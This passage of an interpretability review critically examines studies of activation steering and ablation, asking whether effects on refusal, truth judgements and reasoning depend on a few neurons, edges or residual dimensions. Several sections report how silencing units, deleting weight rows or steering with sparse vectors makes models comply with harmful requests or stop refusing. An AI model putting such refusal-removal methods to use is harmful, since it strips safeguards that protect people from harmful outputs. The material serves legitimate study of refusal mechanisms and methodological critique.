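Testing the complement (all the units outside the set) helps identify redundancy. In the saturating example at full strength, $a$ and its complement, $b$, each retain 100% of the effect. If ten neurons retain 90% of a steering effect and all the other neurons also retain 90% without them, the ten are not the only sufficient group. If the complement retains almost nothing, the case for concentration is much stronger.

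### Matched controls and new prompts

Random neurons make a weak control when most neurons hardly respond to the vector. Overwriting ten of them has almost no effect, so nearly any top-ranked set will have a larger one. The controls should come from the same layers as the selected neurons, have similar activations on ordinary text and change by similar amounts under steering.

The last condition is difficult to meet because no other neurons changed as much as the top ten. The experimenter can add lower-ranked neurons to the control set until its total squared change matches that of the top ten, but this works only if the top ten account for less than half of the total across all neurons. Alternatively, the experimenter can give ten control neurons artificial changes of the same size, adjusted for the lengths of their output directions. This keeps the number of neurons equal, but the model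 might never produce such values itself.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for units behind refusal in ten models that accept both images and text. They counted a neuron's gate and up values as separate units, and also included coordinates of attention outputs. For each candidate, they replaced the activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal as the first word dropped. The drop had to stand out from the drops for 300 control units after a correction for testing many candidates. Because they matched controls by layer but not by activation size, some candidates may have stood out simply by being more active than the controls.

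The same study shows why the final test should use prompts from a different source. Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 units per model using harmful text. Silencing them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. The few units they found using harmful images did not transfer reliably. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing a single unit cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the original collection but had no effect on images from elsewhere, so testing only on the held-out images would have missed the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes related evidence that different templates for the same task lead to systematically different circuits.

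The choice of $y$ needs a similar check. In some of the ten models, silencing the text units mostly removed stock refusal phrases, but a judge given the whole response still classified many responses as refusals. A measure based on the first word can miss these remaining refusals.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

Even if the same neurons change most in every sample of text, they may not be the ones that cause the effect. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stable rankings identify units that matter. The team ranked and deleted rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row of a gate or up matrix belongs to one neuron, and setting it to zero switches that neuron off. Each row of the other matrices corresponds to one coordinate of either attention's internal vectors or a block's output.

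The first test concerned general language ability. For each ranking method, Eswar and colleagues deleted the 30% of rows it ranked least important and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. A good ranking should do little damage. They also measured the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Ranking method | Rank correlation | Perplexity after deletion |
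|---|---|---|
| Weight size times activation (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings did by far the most damage. Both rely on the sizes of weights or activations, whereas integrated gradients and relevance propagation estimate how much each row contributes to the model's output. Ranking neurons by how much their activations change is similarly based on size. Finding the same neurons in repeated samples would show that the measurement is reproducible, but not that those neurons cause the behaviour.

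The second test was specific to refusal. Eswar and colleagues used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to find rows that favoured compliance with the harmful ones in particular, and deleted them so that the model would refuse more often. As a control, they deleted equally many random rows from each layer. With the rows chosen by relevance propagation, the refusal rates in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

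| Type of harmful request | Rows deleted | Selected rows | Random rows, average of three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The particular rows therefore matter, as well as the layers. Some of the gaps between selected and random rows are hard to interpret, though. The unedited model already refused 49% of the hateful requests, and random deletion lowered that rate, which made the selected rows look better by comparison. Deleting 10% of the rows also reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics to zero, so the random controls for medical and legal requests may have stopped refusing because the model could no longer write sensible answers. Using controls that do as much damage to unrelated text as the selected rows do would separate this general damage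 from a specific effect on refusal.

Deletion based on mean activation did worse than random deletion on hateful requests, lowering refusal from 49% to 12%. Deletions based on relevance propagation and integrated gradients raised refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

### Several small sets may each suffice

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both found rows whose deletion made the models refuse, but the rows were mostly different. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% (the number of shared rows divided by the number in either set) was 3% to 6% in all four models. About 6% to 11% of the rows in one set therefore also appeared in the other, compared with about 1% for two random sets of this size. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, but do not claim that any of these sets is necessary.

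*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested subsets of 12 selected neurons in a similar way. The smallest subset that changed the model's answer had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each passed the paper's numerical criterion for changing the answer, though the paper did not confirm this by generating text. For nine questions that the model answered confidently, every pair of subsets sufficient to change the answer shared at least one neuron. The shared neurons could be hard to replace, but the overlap could also reflect the small pool, since two separate subsets of seven cannot fit into a group of 12.

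There are about 850 million ways to choose 10 units from 40. If the answer changes whenever the units' combined push passes a threshold, many of these choices may work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes this argument formally. As the number of possible circuits grows, some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly identical outputs, and a model whose answer has some margin will give the same answer with any of them. The proof shows that such alternatives exist in general, but not how many exist for a particular behaviour.

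Evidence from one other task suggests that redundancy is limited. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a circuit for distinguishing living things from objects, removed it, and repeated the search. In four models, the second search found no compact circuit that could make the distinction, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. A similar test for steering would exclude the first sufficient set of neurons, rank the rest, and measure $R$ for the new top $k$.

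### Compensation by later layers

A necessity test can underestimate a unit's contribution because later layers can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer (removing its normal contribution) caused another layer to partly compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 0.7 of the original contribution, so the test showed only the remaining 0.3.

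The best-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the correct name's 2.57-logit lead over the other name by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as one would predict from the individual removals.

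A backup component that does nothing in the intact model can't be told apart there from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. Given a random backup head and a random non-backup head, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that matched the main heads in damage, change in output and depth, the figure fell to 40%, so disturbing the model by a similar amount was not enough to reveal the backups.

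Li and colleagues looked for backup units by repeating their search after silencing the units they had already found. Depending on the model, the first round found 38% to 78% of the text units they eventually confirmed. Some of the later units may simply have narrowly missed the threshold in the first round.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is not a backup switching on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations gradually from the value for a true statement to the value for its false counterpart, or the reverse. With $\lambda=1$ for the original value and $\lambda=-1$ for the opposite one, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was roughly a straight line,

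$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which means they counteracted the main neurons even before those neurons were weakened, and weakening the neurons reduced this effect. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion may not hold for other units. They tested only one task besides the name task. In that task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

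If steering activates counterweights like these, they could be among the neurons that change most even though they reduce the effect. Suppose neuron A adds 10 to the target logit, other neurons add 5, and a later neuron B responds to A by subtracting 7. The full steering effect is 8. If the experimenter holds A at its unsteered value and lets B respond, 5 remains, so A accounts for 38% of the effect. If B stays frozen at its steered value, −2 remains, so A accounts for 125%. The sufficiency test gives the same two percentages, depending on whether B responds. The 38% is A's total effect, including the reactions it causes, and the 125% is its effect without them, so a paper should state which neurons were frozen.

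Normalisation can also compensate, because removing a large contribution enlarges everything else the next block reads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this can make up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. However, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation.

Because units interact, an experimenter should patch the top $k$ together rather than add up the effects of separate patches. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses what separate patches can miss when the units have linear connections and any cubic formula might relate their values to the output. Separate patches leave 30% of the dimensions of this family of formulas undetermined for two units and 71% for five. The interactions may still be small in practice. In an exploratory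 test on the name task, changing an earlier head altered a later head's measured effect by a median of 2.6%.

### Effects that bypass the neurons

The steering vector also reaches the output layer directly. If $x$ is the rest of the final residual stream, the vector's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\lVert x+\alpha v\rVert}\,(g\odot w_t)\cdot v,$$

where $w_t$ holds the output layer's weights for that token, $g$ holds the final normalisation weights, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The sufficiency run doesn't contain the vector, so it misses this contribution even when every neuron has its steered value.

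Suppose steering raises a logit by 8, of which 5 comes directly from the vector and 3 comes through neurons. All the neurons together retain only 38% of the effect. If ten of them supply 2.7 of the 3, those ten retain 34% of the full effect but 90% of the part that neurons carry. Both percentages are useful, but reporting only the second would make ten neurons seem responsible for nearly all of the steering effect.

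The experimenter can isolate the direct path by adding $\alpha v$ just before the final normalisation and nowhere else. Steering at the usual layer and then subtracting $\alpha v$ just before the final normalisation leaves the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects may not add up exactly to the full effect, since normalisation depends on both.

A steering vector can also act through attention. Sinii and colleagues tested this with the vector they trained one layer before the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they bypassed attention, part of the accuracy gain disappeared, and feeding the vector into the value computation of a single attention head recovered that part. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a vector present at every position passes through in full regardless of where the head attends. The head therefore added a second fixed vector to the stream just before the MLP. In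 Llama, no single head had this effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces refusal vectors through the connections between components and also examines how they pass through attention values.

The direct path may help explain why some concepts are easier to steer than others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers. For each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, Billa scored each layer by the fraction of prompts for which the correct answer was already the top word, then steered with difference-in-means vectors. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's best score and the largest increase steering produced in the target word's probability was between 0.86 and 0.91.

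Billa proposes that steering works when the output layer maps the vector onto the target word. A classifier trained on the activations could identify the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering had no effect at early layers, where the information was not in a form that the output layer could use. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector for Paris changed answers about London when Billa added it at layer 22, where the logit-lens score was 0.20, but not at layer 13, where the score was zero.

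Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and cannot be steered at all. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three models. Depth also complicates the result, because both the score and the steering effect rise towards the end of the model. In a separate analysis of five broader concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for the layer. Some concepts also did not fit the pattern. For example, the score for whether a number is odd or even reached 0.27, but steering raised the target probability by only 0.003, because the vector did not point towards the word "odd".

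These results suggest that the direct path accounts for much of the effect for one-word answers, but Billa did not separate its contribution from that of later neurons. Subtracting the vector before the final normalisation would separate the two. A behaviour such as sycophancy has no single target word, so its steering vector may depend more on later layers.

### Using downstream connections to predict which features steer

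Two SAE-like features can promote the same words and still have different effects. In preliminary notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Two features related to green were active on the same token, and both promoted words for green and responded to similar text. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing.

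The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that affected the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A feature can thus be active on a prompt without affecting the answer, yet affect the answer to a closely related question.

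To see whether connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer. On their scale, 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

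| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted words, but the improvement was modest. With only ten groups, moving the correct feature from last place to first in one group would shift the average by about 0.1, roughly the difference between the first and last rows. Connections could still help an experimenter choose which of the changed units to patch first.

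## Steering with most of the vector's dimensions removed

Several studies have set many of a steering vector's coordinates to zero and found that the vector still works. This does not by itself show that the effect depends on a few residual dimensions, because under the Gaussian null, a vector with no special relationship to the residual axes would also still work with many coordinates set to zero.

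### Part of the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL

In 2023, Turner and colleagues added only the first $n$ coordinates of their wedding vector, raising $n$ from 0 to 1,600 in steps of 160, and counted wedding-related words in 100 continuations of each of six prompts. The count generally rose fairly smoothly with $n$. For one prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", the first 1,120 coordinates produced more wedding-related words than all 1,600.

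The researchers had expected partial vectors to fail, because they thought that dropping half the coordinates would leave a vector pointing in a very different direction. The geometry is more forgiving. Suppose that the squared length of a steering vector $v$ is spread fairly evenly over the residual dimensions. The first fraction $f$ of its coordinates then forms a vector

$$u\approx f\,v+e,\qquad \lVert e\rVert=\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,\lVert v\rVert,$$

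where $e$ is perpendicular to $v$. With 1,120 of 1,600 coordinates, $f$ is 0.7. The model receives the original vector at 70% of its strength, plus an unrelated vector 46% as long as the original. The cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ is $\sqrt f$, or 0.84. Even half the coordinates give a similarity of 0.71, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.025.

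The unrelated part may do little harm. When Turner and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as their anger vector, GPT-2-XL's text showed little qualitative change. At ten times that length, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent. Removing coordinates from a dense wedding vector should therefore act like scaling it down, which fits the smooth curves.

They took the exceptional prompt as evidence that the wedding feature lines up with particular residual axes. Steering strength could also explain that prompt's result. They added the vector at strength 4, which made the partial vector about as strong as the complete vector at 2.8, and steering too hard can make the text less coherent and the topic less frequent. Adding the complete vector at strength 2.8 would test this explanation.

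A partial vector could also have a stronger effect than the full one by chance, even if the vector is dense. Suppose a later component reads the stream through weights that have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with $v$. Keeping 1,120 of the 1,600 coordinates then gives that component 70% of the full signal on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. In about one case in ten, the component would receive a stronger signal from the partial vector than from the full one.

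### Dropping dimensions at random or by size

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha compared several rules for choosing which coordinates to drop. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to refuse harmless requests and to answer harmful ones. In Gemma and Llama they used three vectors: a difference in means and two vectors trained with the model frozen. They trained one with next-token prediction, to make the desired responses more probable, and the other with preference optimisation, to favour those responses over undesired ones. In Qwen they used only the difference in means.

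In Gemma, the vectors kept most of their effect until the researchers had dropped about 40% of the coordinates at random, or about 80% starting with the smallest. Under the Gaussian null, the vectors left at these two limits are about equally close to the original direction. A random 60% of the coordinates holds about 60% of the squared length, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the original vector. The largest 20% holds 65%, which gives 0.81. These similarities are calculated from the null, not measured in the paper.

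The same calculation explains much of the detail in Gemma's results. The table below shows results for the difference-in-means vector on a benchmark of harmful requests. The compliance rate is the share of requests whose responses a separate safety model judged unsafe. It was 1% without steering.

| Coordinates dropped | Order | Squared length kept (calculated) | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
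| None | | 100% | 85% |
| 53% | Smallest first | 91% | 84% |
| 33% | Random | 67% | 84% |
| 84% | Smallest first | 58% | 74% |
| 53% | Random | 47% | 60% |
| 95% | Smallest first | 28% | 29% |
| 84% | Random | 16% | 8% |

The compliance rate falls as the vector keeps less of its squared length, whichever rule the researchers used. With 84% of the coordinates removed, the vector may work well or barely work, depending on how much of the original direction remains. The results in these rows can be explained without assuming that the large coordinates matter for any reason beyond their size.

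Steering still worked in Llama with more of the vector removed. With the vector from next-token prediction, keeping a random 7% of the coordinates gave a compliance rate of 75%, compared with 88% for the whole vector. The whole vector is probably much stronger than compliance requires, so a small part of it is enough, since a random 7% is unlikely to consist of especially important dimensions. The random 7% was not enough to produce refusal. Llama refused every harmless request in the test with the whole vector, but answered 97% of them with the random 7%.

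Qwen does not fit the Gaussian calculation. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the largest four or so of the 4,096 coordinates in its steering vector, the compliance rate was still 44%, half the rate with the full vector. If the coordinates were Gaussian, those four would account for about 1% of the vector's squared length. Either they account for much more, or the model is unusually sensitive to them. Massive dimensions like the one that dominated Reblitz-Richardson's measurements of an earlier Qwen model could produce both effects.

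### Choosing dimensions by their effect on the output

The other two rules use gradients. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which a change in coordinate $i$ shifts the model towards the steered response, averaged over steering strengths from zero to full. One rule keeps the coordinates with the largest $|g_i|$, and the other keeps those with the largest $|v_i g_i|$, an estimate of how much each coordinate contributes to the steering effect. With either rule, the vectors kept most of their effect until about 85% of the coordinates were removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

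These rules need their own null, because choosing coordinates by their effect would help even in an arbitrary coordinate system. After a random rotation, the coordinates of both $v$ and $g$ are approximately Gaussian. The expected contribution $v_i g_i$ then grows with $g_i^2$, so the 15% of coordinates with the largest gradients account for 56% of the total $\sum_i v_i g_i$, the same share as the 15% with the largest $|v_i|$. Ranking by the product raises the share, to almost 80% if $v$ and $g$ are nearly perpendicular. These calculations assume that the behaviour responds linearly to the vector. A behaviour that saturates could keep nearly its full effect with a smaller share of the total.

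With 84% of coordinates dropped, the results for Gemma are weak evidence of concentration. Dropping coordinates by the gradient rule left compliance at 83%, compared with 74% for dropping the smallest first. The gap was larger with 95% dropped, at 65% versus 29%. Some residual dimensions apparently matter more than the sizes of their coordinates imply.

The evidence from Llama is stronger. With about 117 of the difference-in-means vector's 3,072 coordinates, steering toward compliance made the model comply with 83% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full vector, and steering toward refusal left it answering only 4% of harmless requests. With nine coordinates selected by gradient, compliance with harmful requests was still 83%, compared with 13% for nine random coordinates and 11% for the nine largest. In a random basis, the nine coordinates with the largest gradients would account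 for only about 3% of the total first-order effect, so this result is hard to attribute to ordinary Gaussian variation. Cheng and colleagues computed the gradients on other requests, so the nine coordinates were not merely fitted to this benchmark.

However, the nine-coordinate vector no longer induced refusal. The model answered 96% of harmless requests, compared with 3% under the full vector. Nine coordinates were enough to disrupt refusal but not to induce it, perhaps because disrupting a behaviour requires less specific information.

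The effect on ordinary text raises the same concern. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on general text for the difference-in-means vectors at each cutoff of the gradient rule:

| Model | No steering | Full vector | Fewest coordinates | Coordinates dropped in that vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 99.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 99.9% |

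Setting coordinates to zero can only make a vector shorter, yet the shortest vectors did the most damage to unrelated text. The gradient rule may therefore select dimensions that affect the model's output in general. Some could be massive dimensions, or ordinary ones that normalisation multiplies by large learned weights. The sparsity results include no comparison with either group. A direct test would keep the same nine dimensions but fill them with random signs, or with the coordinates of an unrelated steering vector. If compliance rose just as much, the model's sensitivity to those dimensions would explain the result better than the refusal vector's content.

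At every cutoff above zero, each pair of the three kinds of vector also shared more retained dimensions than chance would explain. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a small shared subspace for refusal. But the gradient depends mostly on the later layers and the behaviour under test, which were the same for all three vectors in each model, so dimensions with a strong general influence on the output would be retained for all three. Repeating the ranking for vectors that steer unrelated behaviours would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

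### Half the dimensions under projection

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, tested truncation when steering by projection instead of addition. For each of four models, they kept the fewest coordinates that held 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, which were 51% to 54% of the residual dimensions. Steering with only these coordinates had 97% to 102% of the full direction's effect. They conclude that refusal lines up partly with the residual axes.

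A Gaussian vector needs its largest 55% of coordinates to reach 95% of its squared length, so the refusal directions are only slightly more concentrated than random ones. A vector with Laplace-distributed coordinates would need about 44%. This is consistent with the researchers' plots, from which they describe the coordinates as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails and count one to eight outliers per model.

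The steering result doesn't require alignment with the axes either. With $r$ scaled to length 1 and $m$ equal to 1 for the retained coordinates and 0 for the others, the main formula for the masked intervention is

$$x\leftarrow x-\big((x\odot m)\cdot r\big)\,r.$$

The mask affects how the model's component along $r$ is measured, but the formula then subtracts a multiple of the whole vector $r$, which changes every residual dimension. The paper's protocol for testing general abilities gives a different formula,

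$$x\leftarrow x-(x\cdot r)\,(m\odot r),$$

and describes it as the one used throughout. This version measures the component with all the coordinates and changes only the retained ones. The difference matters for the claim, since only the second formula steers half the dimensions. But if $x$ consists of a component along $r$ and nothing else, either formula removes 95% of that component. Both should work about equally well for a direction with no special relationship to the axes.

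Siu and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they steered with the smallest coordinates, which had little effect even though they made up 46% to 60% of the dimensions, about as many as the large set. But the two sets were not matched in their share of the vector's squared length. The small coordinates are the ones left after removing the large set, so they hold only 5% to 10% of it, and projection with them would leave at least 90% of the refusal component in place. This control would therefore give the same result for a dense direction.

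For the other control, they rotated the refusal direction at random, kept its largest coordinates and applied the result to the unrotated activations. The effect fell to between 1% and 11% of the original. Rotating the direction but not the activations produces a random direction. Projecting that out should have almost no effect on refusal even with every coordinate present, so this control doesn't test truncation. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, both controls gave 11% to 15% of the full steering rate, possibly because these models answer some of the harmful requests without steering.

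Siu and colleagues also looked for a shared set of dimensions in the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks. The dimensions where a block's output was largest did not match those where the refusal direction is largest, and they differed from block to block. They suggest that sparsity emerges when these outputs add up. A simpler reading is that the sum is nearly Gaussian, and therefore hardly sparse, because it combines many contributions with little in common.

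### Truncating the same vector in a random basis

None of these experiments includes the control that would separate axis alignment from ordinary geometry. The experimenter should express the steering vector in a random basis, truncate it there, and convert the result back:

$$v_Q=Q^\top T_k(Qv),$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation and $T_k$ keeps the $k$ largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ equals the number of dimensions, $v_Q$ is just $v$, whatever the rotation. With smaller $k$, it is an approximation to $v$ built from $k$ arbitrary directions instead of $k$ residual axes. The model's weights and activations stay as they are. This differs from the rotation test above, where the rotated vector never returns to its original direction.

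The experimenter repeats this with many rotations and plots the steering effect retained against $k$ for the residual axes and the random bases. If the curves coincide, the residual axes are no better than arbitrary ones for compressing the vector. If truncating along the residual axes preserves more of the effect, the vector's coordinates on those axes may be more unequal than Gaussian ones, so that truncation keeps more of its length, or its large coordinates may fall on dimensions to which the model is especially sensitive. Plotting the effect against the share of squared length kept helps to distinguish these explanations, because only the second would lead to different effects when the shares are equal.

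The invented network shows that truncating a vector can preserve less of its effect in the original basis than in a random one. The network's vector $s$ has 1,024 coordinates of equal size, so any 512 of them hold half the squared length. Adding the truncated version of $10s$ raises neuron 1's input by 5, from −2 to 3. In a random basis, the largest 512 coordinates hold 93% of the squared length and raise the input by 9.3. A researcher who ran only the second test could report that half the dimensions retain nearly all the effect, even though $s$ is spread as evenly as possible across the original coordinates.

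Two additions would make the comparison more informative. The first is to steer with the complete vector at reduced strength, which shows how much of the effect survives truncation because the original strength was higher than necessary. Truncation that keeps a share $q$ of the squared length leaves a component of $q$ times the original strength along $v$, so the natural strength for this comparison is $q\alpha$. The second is to rotate only the ordinary dimensions and leave the massive ones alone. A full rotation spreads each massive dimension over all the coordinates, so one outlier could account for the entire advantage of the residual axes.

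The same control works for the gradient rules. The gradient in the rotated basis is $Qg$, so the experimenter can rotate the existing gradients instead of computing new ones. Running this control on Llama's nine dimensions would replace the 3% calculated above with a measured compliance rate.

### Connections and components that carry the effect

A vector that is dense across residual dimensions may still act through relatively few parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues divided the layers after the injection point into edges, each linking the injected vector or the output of an attention head or MLP to the input of a later component. They used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributed to the steered response. Then they steered the model while holding all but the edges with the largest estimated contributions at their unsteered values, and measured how this affected the logit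 difference between the tokens chosen with and without steering.

Keeping about 900 of Gemma's 8,790 edges, or 10%, preserved 85% of the steering effect. Preserving as much took 13,500 of 124,441 edges (11%) in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 (8%) in Qwen. The remaining edges alone preserved almost none of the effect, and random sets twice the size of the selected ones preserved less than 10%.

In Gemma and Llama, a set of edges found with one kind of vector also worked for the other two, although the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through largely the same connections.

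However, an edge that starts or ends at an MLP covers all the neurons in that block, so 10% of the edges could involve nearly every neuron in the later layers. The most important edges led disproportionately to the output layer. Of the top 100 for Gemma's difference-in-means vector, 34 ended there, although only 100 of the 8,790 edges do. Another 50 ended at MLPs and 16 at the part of attention that computes values. None ended at the queries or keys, which determine the attention weights.

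Further interventions confirmed the small role of attention patterns. The table gives the average loss of steering performance over the three models and both kinds of request:

| Intervention during steering | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Hold attention weights at their unsteered values | 9 points |
| Hold attention values at their unsteered values | 64 points |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47 points |
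| Remove the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45 points |

The losses overlap because a change in attention values also affects later MLPs. They still show that the vector works mainly by changing what attention heads copy, and hardly by changing which tokens they attend to. Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to the fixed vector that steering makes each head add to the residual stream. They found words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition", even for a steering vector that did not itself correspond to meaningful words. One influential head worked against the steering, much like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, and its vector yielded related words only after its sign was reversed.

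Siu and colleagues traced the refusal direction back to the attention and MLP blocks that produce it. They projected the direction out of the outputs of individual blocks, and removed blocks from this set one at a time as long as the steering effect persisted. The final sets contained 28% to 48% of the earlier blocks and retained 88% to 101% of the effect of steering the residual stream at a single point.

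The excluded blocks retained 2% of the effect in Gemma and 3% in Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral and 35% in Qwen. The Mistral and Qwen figures may again partly reflect requests that the models answer without steering. Random sets of the same size would be a fairer control, because the elimination procedure excludes the least useful blocks.

The selected blocks contributed only 50% to 63% of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. Removing about half of that difference was apparently enough to change the behaviour, which again suggests that full-strength steering is stronger than necessary. At the start of the elimination, dropping any one block made almost no difference. The final set also depended on how the procedure broke ties. Across four runs per model, 8 to 12 blocks appeared every time, while another 3 to 9 varied between runs with little effect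 on performance. Several overlapping sets are therefore sufficient, and each block contains thousands of neurons.

### Rescaling at most 100 coordinates

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, a method that starts from individual coordinates instead of cutting down a vector. It changes at most 100 coordinates in the outputs of attention heads or MLPs. In the MLP version, each coordinate corresponds to a residual dimension in one layer, not to a neuron.

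AUSteer chooses units by how consistently they respond. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs of examples, such as a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one. For each unit, they counted how often its activation was higher in the positive example and how often it was lower, and used the larger proportion as the unit's score. A unit that rises slightly in every pair scores higher than one that rises a lot in half of them, which keeps large-magnitude units from dominating the ranking. With 1,000 pairs, the best of 131,072 independent units would score about 0.57 by chance.

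The method then multiplies each selected activation instead of adding a fixed amount:

$$x_i\leftarrow(1+\gamma_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is $\alpha$ times the score, with a minus sign if the unit is usually lower in positive examples. The researchers tuned both the number of units and the strength $\alpha$ for each task.

| Model | No steering | Best method that steers whole blocks | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, MLP |
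|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 78.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

These are average accuracies on five tests of common sense and mathematics. The methods in the third column alter whole attention heads or thousands of residual dimensions. Tuning explains little of the gain, at least in LLaMA2, where choosing the settings on 100 validation examples gave 61.0% accuracy instead of 61.3%.

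The choice of units matters. In Gemma2-9B, steering random units raised the average from 78.2% to only 79.1%, while steering the units AUSteer selected raised it to 84.0%. Selecting units by the size of their activation difference gave 83.1%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the consistency score. Different tasks shared very few units, which makes it less likely that AUSteer works by disturbing the same few outlier dimensions every time.

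But changing only a few units can still be a large intervention. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. With $\alpha=50$ and a score of 1, AUSteer multiplies an activation by 51. If a block output has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, its length is 64, and scaling a single coordinate this way changes the vector by 50. The paper describes the scaling as preserving each activation's sign, but a unit with a negative $\gamma_i$ changes sign at these strengths. With $\alpha=8$ and a score of 0.9, its activation is multiplied by −6.2. A stricter control would use random units with similar activations, so that the changes match in size as well as in number.

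Feng and colleagues found that steering too many units made the results worse. On a test of causal reasoning, LLaMA2's accuracy was 70.8% without steering and 82.8% with fewer than 100 units steered. It fell to 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000. They attribute the decline to units that promote irrelevant or harmful tokens. Multiplying a unit's activation also amplifies everything else the unit contributes to, so the side effects grow with the number of units. Adding a dense steering vector need not have this problem, because its many small changes can combine along one direction.

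In a separate experiment on yes-or-no questions, LLaMA2's accuracy was 74.5% when steering one coordinate of an attention head, 73.7% when steering the whole head, and 70.5% without steering. That coordinate was the best of the 32 the researchers tried, out of 128 in the head. With 3,270 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the narrow lead over the whole head could be partly luck.

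AUSteer shows that large changes to a few well-chosen coordinates can improve a model's answers, but not that an ordinary steering vector acts through those coordinates. An experimenter could test this by adding a difference-in-means vector for the same task while holding the selected coordinates at their unsteered values. If most of the improvement remained, the vector would not depend on those coordinates.

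## Behaviours changed through small sets of neurons

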